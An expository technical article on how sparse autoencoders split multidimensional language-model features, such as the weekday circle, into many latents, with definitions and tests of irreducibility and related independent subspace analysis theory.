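# Finding irreducibly multidimensional features in sparse-autoencoder dictionaries

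## Sparse autoencoders and features that need more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rebuilds each snapshot of the activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into the variables and steps they compute with. SAEs suit variables that take up one direction each, but some variables need more. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE trained on such a model tends to cover the circle with many separate directions, and its output doesn't show that those directions belong together.

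### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Mistral 7B, an open model that much of this research uses, the list has 4,096 entries, so each vector is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

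The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions, which are fixed mixtures of entries, are often easier to interpret. The best-known example comes from older word-embedding models, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In its usual form, it holds that each feature (a property of the input that the model represents) has its own direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature applies.

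Mistral's space has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be exactly perpendicular to one another. The model plainly tracks more properties of text than that, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension, and the small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are present at once.

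Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the hypothesis a precise form. They write the activation vector for an input x as

f(x) = A z(x),

where the M columns of A are the feature directions and z(x) lists M non-negative strengths, of which at most K differ from zero. If the directions are well enough spread and the inputs vary enough, they prove, this description is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every activation vector exactly must, on some input, use at least twice as many directions at once. They call the features "atomic" for this reason. Each one is a single number multiplying a single direction.

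### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activation vectors really are sparse sums of this kind, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes a list of activations from the vector x:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

Here W is a matrix, b and c are constant shifts (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry fᵢ belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

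x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ, the latent's decoder vector, has length 1. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty uses the sum of the activations as a substitute for the number of active latents, because a count changes in jumps and gradient-based training needs something smooth. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input, setting the rest to zero.

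Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They preferred this simple encoder to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because those might recover structure that the model itself cannot access.

Many papers also call the latents "features", which is harmless if each feature gets one latent but makes it harder to notice when a single feature is split across twenty.

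### The days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the days of the week arranged in calendar order around a circle in both Mistral 7B and GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model. In the idealised version, Monday is day 0, Sunday is day 6, and day α sits at (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 2πα/7.

| Day | cos θ | sin θ |
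|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Reading along one direction means keeping one column and losing the other. The cosine column alone separates Monday from the other days, but it gives the same value to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly breaks these ties but puts the days in a shuffled order (Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday for a tilt of a quarter of a day), with some neighbouring values close enough for a little noise to confuse them. For a continuous circle no tilt helps, because every value between the two extremes belongs to two points on the circle. One direction is therefore enough to identify Monday reasonably well,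 but not to determine reliably which day it is. With two directions, the sine column distinguishes Tuesday from Sunday, and the pair of values determines the angle.

A few terms help extend this picture to thousands of dimensions. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling them and adding the results. A span is always a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). On the ideal circle, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90.

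Researchers look for such a circle inside a real model with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies next most, and so on. They then plot the points against two of these directions, called components. In GPT-2 the weekday circle usually shows up in the second and third components. The first, according to Engels and colleagues, is an intensity that appears in the plot as the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. A component that all the days share also raises the cosine similarity between their vectors. If it were as long as the circle's radius, the similarity of Monday and Thursday would rise from −0.90 to about 0.05, and that of Monday and Tuesday to 0.81.

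A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single coordinate, the angle, locates any point on it, and an embedding dimension of 2, because the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted colours from the model Llama 3.1 8B and found that they lie roughly on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate. This surface has intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 3. Smooth, usually curved shapes like these are called manifolds, though Bhalla and colleagues admit that using the term here is partly convention and partly hope, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) use a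 feature's "dimension" to mean its embedding dimension, which is the one that matters for an autoencoder because the decoder vectors have to span the flat space in which the shape lies.

### Seven latents where two would do

Two directions are enough to describe the weekday circle, but there is a reason for an SAE to use more. A short calculation with the idealised circle shows why.

ReLU activations are never negative, so two latents pointing along the two axes reach only a quarter of the plane, unless the bias b shifts the origin far enough for that quarter to contain the whole circle. With such a shift, the two activations are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. Both latents are active on every day, and their activations add up to 2 on average. Four latents, one for each direction along each axis, need no shift, and their total averages about 1.27. With seven latents, each pointing straight at one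 day, only one is active at a time, with activation 1. All three dictionaries reconstruct the seven points perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lowest for the seven latents. A dictionary with enough spare latents will therefore tend to learn a "Monday" latent, a "Tuesday" latent and so on. Each is perfectly interpretable, but none of them represents the circle.

Engels and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy experiment with points spread evenly around a circle instead of clustered at seven places. An autoencoder with two latents used both on every input, and its bias shifted to make that possible. With ten latents, the bias stayed near zero, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active on any one point. No particular set of ten directions was the natural one, since rotating them all by the same angle would have worked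 equally well.

Trained dictionaries are messier than this. Dalili and Mahdavi looked at the months of the year in Mistral 7B, which also form a ring. Of the 77 latents they selected for responding to month names, the 12 that contributed most to the months' representation accounted for only 28% of the activation within that set. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example that is easier to interpret. A curve for temperature has one latent at its cold end, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and another at its hot end for extreme heat. Both labels are correct, but a reader who saw them separately in a list of thousands would have no reason to suspect a temperature scale.

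### Multidimensional does not mean non-linear

Because a circle is curved, early discussion often treated these results as evidence that the linear representation hypothesis was false. A draft of the paper by Engels and colleagues started an argument about this in 2024, and the resulting usage is now fairly standard.

In a 2024 note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that the earlier definition of a linear representation had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and that making a feature more intense lengthens its vector without changing its direction. The weekday circle fails the first claim but can satisfy the second. Its component in the plane adds to whatever else the activation vector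 contains, and moving outward from the origin through Tuesday's point gives more of Tuesday, while the day changes only with the angle. Conversely, a network could put all seven days on one line and distinguish them only by length, which would make the code one-dimensional but non-linear.

Olah thought the second claim was much more important. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need only modest changes, whereas if features do not add and scale, it is "back to the drawing board". The note also explains why so much of the earlier evidence that features are directions still holds. The ray through any one point on the circle behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so a probe for "Tuesday" finds a direction and works, but no set of these rays is privileged over the others.

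Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction in a footnote to their revised paper. Their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and the "non-linear" part is only that this subspace is not a line. They also restated the superposition hypothesis to match. An activation vector becomes

x = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is now a short list of coordinates instead of a single number, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. Different subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each fᵢ is irreducible, roughly meaning that no change of axes breaks it into simpler features. Room is still plentiful. The number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit grows exponentially with the model's dimension, although in the lower bound they prove, the exponent shrinks with the square of the largest feature dimension. If that bound is close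 to the truth, a model gains a lot by keeping each feature in as few dimensions as it can.

The other contribution from that year, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024), points out that under the original superposition hypothesis, directions overlap only because space is limited, so it should not matter which overlaps with which. Suppose someone receives a perfect verbal description of every latent, along with the inputs that activate it, and rebuilds the activation space by assigning the latents to random, nearly perpendicular directions. The copy would have all the right features but would lose the order of the days around the weekday circle. Mendel therefore finds that order more striking than the fact that the days lie close together or share a subspace. One commenter replied that a full table of the overlaps between directions would restore everything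 except an overall rotation. That is true, but the table would hardly explain the geometry, and the original hypothesis gave no reason to expect any pattern in it.

Olah's note also describes a difficulty for anyone looking for these shapes. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, so a model that has to distinguish them may bend the manifold into extra dimensions to separate them. A clean circle in the first few principal components may then be only part of the shape, with the rest in components that look like noise.

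### From feature splitting to a search for manifolds

The idea that features might form manifolds predates the sparse autoencoders that made it an urgent question. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Joshua Batson considered how a vision network might represent the orientation of a curve, whose possible values again form a circle. The network that earlier researchers had examined used about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations, although one neuron could give the angle, or two could give its sine and cosine.

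Five months later, Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their dictionaries. A dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. They named this feature splitting. Their main conjecture was that the model holds many similar one-dimensional features that lie close together, and that a small dictionary merges them into one. In the discussion, they also suggested, without testing it, that some features might be higher-dimensional manifolds, a few of which would have no unique description as a finite number of directions, and that this might be why the splitting continued.

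Engels and colleagues made the first systematic search for multidimensional features. Others had already found circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and a helix in the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark word positions. In work that appeared in 2024, and in a conference version in 2025, Engels and colleagues searched general-purpose language models without specifying beforehand what the features should represent. They found features for the days of the week, the months and, in GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century. That is a short list for two models and thousands of candidate groups, and they say they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

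Peng and colleagues defend the one-dimensional picture with data from SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow. They also found broad features that disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes and returned at larger ones. This is good evidence that many latents correspond to something stable and one-dimensional. It is weaker evidence about features like weekdays, because the three families they followed closely were prefixes, geography and species, none of which is an obvious circle. A dictionary in which most latents are stable can also still contain a minority that are fragments of a larger feature.

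Finding that minority requires working out which latents in a trained dictionary belong together, and whether the subspace they span is one feature or several. Olah's note suggests continuity as a sign of a single feature. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle of weekdays looks like more than seven separate labels. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the points did shift towards the previous day and the next. However, points that fill a plane can still represent two features. Engels and colleagues treat latitude and longitude as separate features, even though a place name brings both at once, because they assume that the value of one carries no information about the other.

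## What makes a multidimensional feature irreducible, and how this is tested

Any two unrelated directions can be paired and called a two-dimensional feature, so the term is useful only if we can distinguish a single feature that needs a plane from two separate features that lie in the same plane. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition for this purpose, along with two numerical tests. The definition and tests are statistical and depend on how a feature's values vary over a body of text, not on what the model does with those values.

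### The definition

Here, a d-dimensional feature is any function f that assigns a list of d numbers to each input in some subset of the possible inputs. The feature is active on those inputs and inactive on the rest. Over a large body of text, the lists from the active inputs form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space, and these points have a probability distribution p. Whether the feature is irreducible depends only on this distribution.

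The feature is reducible if some rotation R and some shift c turn it into two parts,

R f + c = (a, b),

with a holding the first few coordinates and b the others, such that the cloud is either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

It is a mixture if

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b),

where w lies strictly between 0 and 1 and δ(b) puts all its probability on b = 0. The notation is loose, since p(a, b) on the right means the distribution of the remaining points only. In words, a share w of the cloud lies on a flat piece of lower dimension, such as a line in a plane, and the rest of the cloud lies elsewhere. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

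The paper's example of a separable pair is latitude and longitude, which it assumes are independent, though for real places this is only roughly true. Almost every town at New Zealand's longitude is in the southern hemisphere, and almost every town at India's is in the northern, so longitude gives some information about latitude. A Gaussian cloud (the bell curve in several dimensions) is an exact example. When the axes are aligned with the cloud's ellipse-like shape, the coordinates are uncorrelated, which for a Gaussian guarantees independence.

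Engels and colleagues use a one-hot code for dog breeds as an example of a mixture. Each breed has its own axis, and a token gets a 1 on the axis of the breed it names and a 0 on the others. With three breeds, say "beagle", "poodle" and "terrier", the points form a triangle. The line through "beagle" and "poodle" contains two of the three points, so the cloud is a mixture. They explain in an appendix that a two-dimensional object should spread over its plane. If many points lie on one line, that line is probably a simpler feature in its own right.

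Applied strictly, though, this condition also rules out the weekdays. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the seven points and misses the other five, which makes the ideal weekday circle a mixture with w = 2/7. Any finite set of points in a plane is ruled out for the same reason. A uniform circle, with points spread evenly along the whole curve, is not ruled out, because a line crosses it at two places at most, and two places on a continuous curve have probability zero. Since days and months are the best-known candidates for irreducible features, the strict definition is of little practical use, and the softened version is the one that matters in practice.

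### Two scores instead of a yes or no

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing a reveals about b,

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

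and it is zero exactly when the parts are independent. Despite the name, a high separability index means that a feature is hard to separate.

The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. The equation v · f + c = 0 describes a line in the plane, or a hyperplane in more dimensions, and the index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around one. The band's half-width is ε times the typical size of v · f + c across the cloud, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

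They estimate both scores only in two dimensions. For the separability index, they centre the cloud of points, scale it to a root-mean-square distance of √2 from the origin, and clip it to a 6-by-6 square. They then rotate it to 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, compute the mutual information from the counts, and keep the smallest value. For the mixture index, they use gradient descent to search for the best band. Gradient descent needs a smooth objective, but the number of points in the band jumps whenever a point crosses its edge. They therefore replace the jump with an S-shaped curve and sharpen the curve over 10,000 steps until it is a jump again.

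A group of latents usually spans more than two dimensions. When it does, the test projects the group's reconstructed activations onto four planes, spanned by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. It then scores each plane and averages the scores.

### What ideal shapes score

For comparison, this table gives the scores of ideal shapes whose points are equally likely. The values come from applying the two formulas by hand, not from any of the papers.

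| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| Square, four points | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equilateral triangle, three points | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Regular dodecagon, twelve points | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Regular heptagon, seven points | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Uniform circle | infinite | 0.22 |

The square is exactly separable. When the axes are parallel to its sides, each coordinate takes two values, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. If a model placed the four seasons at the corners of a square, they would count as two yes-or-no features under this definition.

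The heptagon takes a little more work. Mutual information equals H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b), where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. Seven equally likely days have an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. At most angles, all seven points differ in both coordinates, so either coordinate identifies the day and the mutual information is the full 2.81 bits. It is lowest when an axis passes through one of the points, as with the cosine and sine of the weekday angles. The cosine then takes only four values, one for Monday and one for each of three tied pairs, and its entropy is

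(1/7) log₂ 7 + (6/7) log₂ (7/2) ≈ 1.95 bits.

The sine still identifies the day, so it determines the cosine, and their mutual information is 1.95 bits. With seven points, no angle produces ties on both axes at once. The dodecagon has such angles because twelve is divisible by four. Its separability index is lower than the heptagon's even though twelve points trace a circle better than seven do, so the index is a poor guide to how round a shape is.

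For the uniform circle, the best band sits just inside the edge, where the curve runs almost parallel to the band. On a circle of radius 1, the band extends from 0.77 to 1.00 and contains about 22% of the circumference.

The mixture index also shows most clearly how weekdays differ from dog breeds, since both are sets of mutually exclusive labels. Seven breeds in a one-hot code occupy six dimensions, and a hyperplane passes through six of the seven points, which gives an index of 0.86. Seven weekdays in a plane have an index of 0.29. If the model also places "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday, the gaps start to fill and the index falls further towards 0.22, the value for a circle. Engels and colleagues note that their definition does not require continuity, but that continuity would lower the mixture index.

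These tests don't set a threshold for calling a feature irreducible. Engels and colleagues tried the two procedures on four synthetic clouds. Their captions describe a cloud with 17.8% of its points in the best band as unlikely to be a mixture and one with 25.9% as likely to be one, although a heading in the same figure labels the latter cloud irreducible. An ideal heptagon, at 28.6%, would be classed as a mixture under any cut-off between those two values. For real groups of latents, they avoid needing a cut-off by ranking the groups against one another, and the rings they had already identified by eye rank near the top.

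### Where the estimates can mislead

On a perfect circle, the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, so the mutual information between them is infinite. A histogram estimate is always finite, but for a shape like this it depends mostly on the grid, and halving the side of the cells adds about one bit. Estimates for different point clouds can still be compared on the same 40-by-40 grid, but the absolute value in bits means little unless noise blurs the curve over several cells.

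Small samples cause a different error. Chance gaps and clumps in the grid look like dependence, so the estimate comes out too high. The coordinates of an evenly filled square, for example, are independent, so the true value is zero. After scaling, the square covers roughly 23 by 23 cells. The estimate at the best angle should be under 0.05 bits with 10,000 points, about 0.4 bits with 1,000, and about 1.5 bits with 200, which is nearly as much as the ideal ring of months. Engels and colleagues treat synthetic clouds with less than 0.5 bits as probably separable. They describe no correction for sample size, so a group of latents that is active on only a few hundred tokens could score well just because the sample is small. The gradient descent can also make a feature look more irreducible than it is, because the mixture index comes out too low if the descent settles on a band that isn't the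 best one.

Testing one plane at a time can also miss structure. For example, a box with three unequal sides, centred on the origin, can be cut in half along each axis to give eight smaller boxes. If points are spread evenly through the four in which the product of the three coordinates is positive, any two coordinates are independent. PCA picks out the box's axes, so the plane of the first two components and the plane of the second and third both look like evenly filled rectangles. Each has a separability index of zero, so the plane-by-plane test would score the feature as perfectly separable. But the feature is irreducible in three dimensions, because the signs of any two coordinates determine the sign of the third and no rotation splits the shape into independent parts.

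The opposite mistake is possible too. Seven equally common breeds in a one-hot code span six dimensions with the same variance in every direction, and projected onto some planes in that space, the seven points form a regular heptagon. Because the variance is equal in every direction, PCA could return one of these planes or any other. Measuring how much of the group's variance lies in the plane can help detect this, since for the breeds it would be only a third.

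### Independent subspace analysis

Statisticians worked on much the same question before researchers looked for circular features in language models. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to undo a linear mixture, such as recordings of several speakers by several microphones, by finding coordinates that are statistically independent of one another. *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) extended ICA to components with more than one dimension and applied it to heart recordings from a pregnant woman, where the mother's heartbeat took up two dimensions and the foetus's took up one.

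Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, looked for subspaces for which the lengths of an image's projections were as independent as possible. Each length measured how strongly some pattern was present, regardless of small shifts in its position. Similarly, in GPT-2's weekday cone, the radius represents intensity and the angle represents the day.

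The general problem became known as independent subspace analysis, and its literature already used the word "irreducible". *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) calls a random vector irreducible if no invertible linear transformation can split off an independent part of lower dimension. Its main theorem states that every random vector with finite covariance splits into independent irreducible parts in only one way, apart from the order of the parts and the choice of coordinates within each. The exception is Gaussian parts, which the theorem puts into one block. Two uncorrelated Gaussians of equal variance stay independent under every rotation, so they have no preferred axes.

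Theis only sketched the proof, as did a later conference paper, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proved uniqueness for any random vector with finite covariance. They concluded that the data determine how many dimensions each subspace has, so the analyst need not choose the number. So if a recovered plane splits into two independent features, there is only one way to split it, unless both are Gaussian.

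Finding the parts is a separate problem. In 2006, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that for some kinds of source one can run ordinary ICA, which returns single directions, and then just sort the directions into groups. Their condition is an inequality. For all weights wᵢ whose squares add up to 1, the coordinates uᵢ of each source must satisfy

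H(Σ wᵢ uᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢ² H(uᵢ),

so a blend of a source's coordinates is at least as unpredictable as the coordinates themselves are on average. Sources with circular or elliptical symmetry satisfy it, and so do two-dimensional sources that look the same after a quarter turn. Nobody had a proof for sources in general. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2012), in *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*, still called the general principle a conjecture.

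Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, turned the idea into a procedure that doesn't require knowing the subspaces' sizes in advance. They ran ICA, measured the mutual information between every pair of coordinates, used these values as link strengths in a network, and split the network into clusters. In a simulation with 30,000 samples, this recovered ten hidden sources of between two and five dimensions each. They also warned that pairwise dependence is sometimes not enough to find the subspaces. It fails for the box with four of its eight parts missing, because every pair of the box's coordinates is independent.

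Researchers who recover circles from SAEs also find single directions first and then group them. ICA returns as many directions as there are dimensions, so it would give two for a circle, and the separation theorem concerns how to sort those two. But an SAE may return seven or ten directions for the same circle, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The two definitions also differ in a way that could matter in practice, because Theis allows any invertible transformation, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features have directions that are not quite perpendicular. Their four points then form a slanted parallelogram instead of a square. No rotation separates the features, and the exact separability index jumps from 0 to 1 bit, although they are as independent as before. (A 40-by-40 grid would miss a very slight slant.) Researchers in independent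 subspace analysis usually whiten the data first, stretching the cloud until it has the same variance in every direction. Szabó and colleagues do this because it turns the unknown transformation into a rotation. Engels and colleagues scale the whole cloud by a single factor, which leaves the slant in place. They also group latents with similar decoder vectors, so slanted pairs are probably common. Whitening each plane before the test looks like an easy improvement.

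The uniqueness theorems cover only separability. In Theis's sense, a one-hot code for dog breeds is irreducible because its coordinates are dependent, since being a beagle rules out being a poodle. No comparable guarantee is possible for the mixture condition of Engels and colleagues, because the seven weekdays form a mixture along 21 lines, one for each pair of days, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

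The theorems are much less useful under superposition. They assume that a linear map can undo the mixing, which requires at least as many measured dimensions as the sources have in total. A model with 4,096 dimensions that stores far more features than that doesn't meet this requirement. Theis's theorem still applies to its activation vectors, since it holds for any random vector with finite covariance, but the unique decomposition might well be a single irreducible block with 4,096 dimensions, which would be useless. The features of a text are also not independent. For example, names of weekdays and months often appear together in dates.

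*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) relaxes several classical assumptions by allowing non-linear mixing and irreducible groups of different sizes, provided that auxiliary information such as class labels is available for the groups. But it, too, covers cases with more measured variables than sources, the reverse of superposition.

In practice, an SAE gets around the problem of having more features than dimensions by first reducing the activation to the part that one group of latents reconstructs. The few dimensions this group spans may well contain no more features than dimensions, and the uniqueness result is then informative again. However, the result describes the SAE's reconstruction, and it applies to the model only if the SAE kept the whole feature and removed everything else.

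### Irreducible for a task

A feature can be reducible under a statistical definition even when a model uses its dimensions together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent in some collection of texts, but a model would still need both to estimate the distance between two cities. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues considered a computational definition that starts from a task instead of a distribution.

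Fix a set of prompts, such as 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and a rule h that reads an answer from the model's output, such as the weekday with the highest score. Let x be the activation vector for one prompt and x′ the vector for another, and write M for the rest of the model, from that layer onwards. A projection P onto a subspace gives a representation space if, for every pair of prompts,

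h(M((I − P)x + P x′)) = h(M(x′)).

In other words, replacing only the part of x inside the subspace changes the answer to that of the other prompt. The whole activation space always qualifies, so the interesting case is a representation space of the lowest dimension. If that dimension is greater than one, the representation is multidimensional. It is reducible if the subspace divides into two perpendicular parts that are both representation spaces, and running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together.

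The motivation comes from group theory, the mathematics of operations such as adding days around a week, where "irreducible representation" is an established term. The condition for reducibility has a flaw. Suppose the two parts make up the entire activation vector, and one part comes from a Monday prompt and the other from a Thursday prompt with a different answer. Under the definition, each part alone determines the answer, so the combined vector would need to produce two answers at once. To fix this, the definition would have to allow the parts to carry different pieces of the answer.

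Engels and colleagues chose the statistical definition because researchers can compute its two indices for thousands of groups of latents without knowing what any of them represents. The computational definition needs a specific set of prompts, so a researcher has to suspect a feature before testing it. The team lists this choice among its limitations and also concedes there that the softened scores yield a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. They used both approaches, searching for candidates with the statistical scores and then intervening on the model to test whether it uses the weekday and month circles.

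### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues also use irreducibility in the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, their restatement of the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ of sparse, irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. "Nearly perpendicular" means that the dot product of any two unit vectors from different features' subspaces is at most a fixed number δ in absolute value.

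The hypothesis would add almost nothing if it didn't require features to be irreducible. One could pair any two one-dimensional features and call the pair multidimensional, or split any multidimensional feature into its coordinates and return to the original hypothesis. For this reason, Engels and colleagues describe their version as the stricter one. They also say that it posits independence between features, but the formal statement only excludes independent parts within a feature and doesn't specify how different features depend on one another.

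Dalili and Mahdavi restate the hypothesis in a form better suited to proofs. They add a noise term, allow at most s features to be active at once, and bound the overlap between subspaces by a number μ, with

s < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

The bound comes from earlier work on recovering which blocks of a sparse signal are active. It is fairly strict, allowing at most five features to be active at once if subspaces overlap by up to 0.1, and at most 50 if they overlap by up to 0.01.

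Dalili and Mahdavi also replace the statistical notion of irreducibility with a geometric one, which they call local richness. A feature is locally rich if its values at some fixed length include every direction in its subspace within some angle of a chosen axis. Seven isolated weekdays don't satisfy this, but a uniform circle does, and so does a round Gaussian cloud, which Engels and colleagues would call separable. Local richness ensures that a feature cannot fit into a smaller subspace, but it doesn't distinguish one feature from two independent ones. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem on how many decoder vectors a sparse dictionary needs relies on this weaker property, so it also applies to a plane that two independent features share.

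## Why a dictionary of single directions splits a multidimensional feature

An SAE can reconstruct a feature of any dimension if a few decoder vectors span the feature's subspace and their latents can all be active together. Sparsity works against this in two ways. It may limit the feature to fewer active latents than it has dimensions, and it may penalize total activation, which a set of more closely spaced directions can reduce. Both effects are easy to calculate for a circle.

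### Too few active latents

Dalili and Mahdavi take a feature of dimension d whose values all have length t, and allow the dictionary at most k active latents for any one value. They ask how many unit decoder vectors it takes to bring every value within a distance ε of the span of some k of them. If k is smaller than d and the feature is locally rich, the number N satisfies

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

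for small enough ε. The constant C depends on d, on k and on the size of the patch of directions that the feature fills. Once k reaches d, a basis of d vectors reconstructs everything exactly.

On the unit circle with k = 1, each point has to make do with a single decoder vector. A vector at an angle φ from the point, scaled as well as possible, misses it by sin φ. An error of 0.1 therefore allows an angle of up to 5.74°, so one line covers 11.5° of the 180° of possible orientations, and the whole circle takes 16 lines. Activations in an SAE cannot be negative, so each latent covers only one end of its line, and the circle takes 32 rays. For an error of 0.01, the numbers rise to 158 lines and 315 rays. (The constant in the proof approaches 1 for a full circle, so the theorem itself guarantees only 10 and 100 lines. Its growth rate is right, but the count is somewhat low.)

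The proof compares areas. On the sphere of possible values, the points within ε of a k-dimensional span form a band whose area shrinks like (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kN^k ways to choose up to k of the N vectors, so the bands together cover an area of at most a constant times N^k (ε/t)^(d−k). That total must be at least the area of the feature's patch, and solving for N gives the exponent.

The exponent falls quickly as k grows. For a ten-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 512 if one latent may be active, by 2 if five may be, and by 1.08 if nine may be. The bound does not apply to the seven weekdays if the model represents them as exactly seven points, because seven vectors then give zero error.

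The theorem assumes a limit on the number of latents available to each feature, but a real autoencoder has at most a limit on the total. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B had budgets of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. These budgets allow a circular feature to use two latents unless other features use up the rest. If 50 features were active on a token, for example, a budget of 64 would allow an average of 1.3 latents per feature.

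Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to inputs with several active features, but they assume that the total number of active latents is below the dimension of the feature in question, a much stricter limit than real budgets. Interference weakens the bound further, because ε becomes ε + η + μst, where η is the noise level, μ the overlap between subspaces, s the number of active features and t their length. With an overlap of 0.01 and ten active features of length 1, the overlap term adds 0.1 to the error, so the bound for a circle never rises above about ten lines, however accurate the reconstruction has to be.

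### What an ℓ1 penalty adds

The ℓ1 penalty (the sum of the activations, weighted by λ) can favour extra directions even when nothing limits the number of active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi start from a dictionary that already contains an orthonormal basis for the feature and compute the best activations for each input. They allow negative activations and multiply the squared error by ½.

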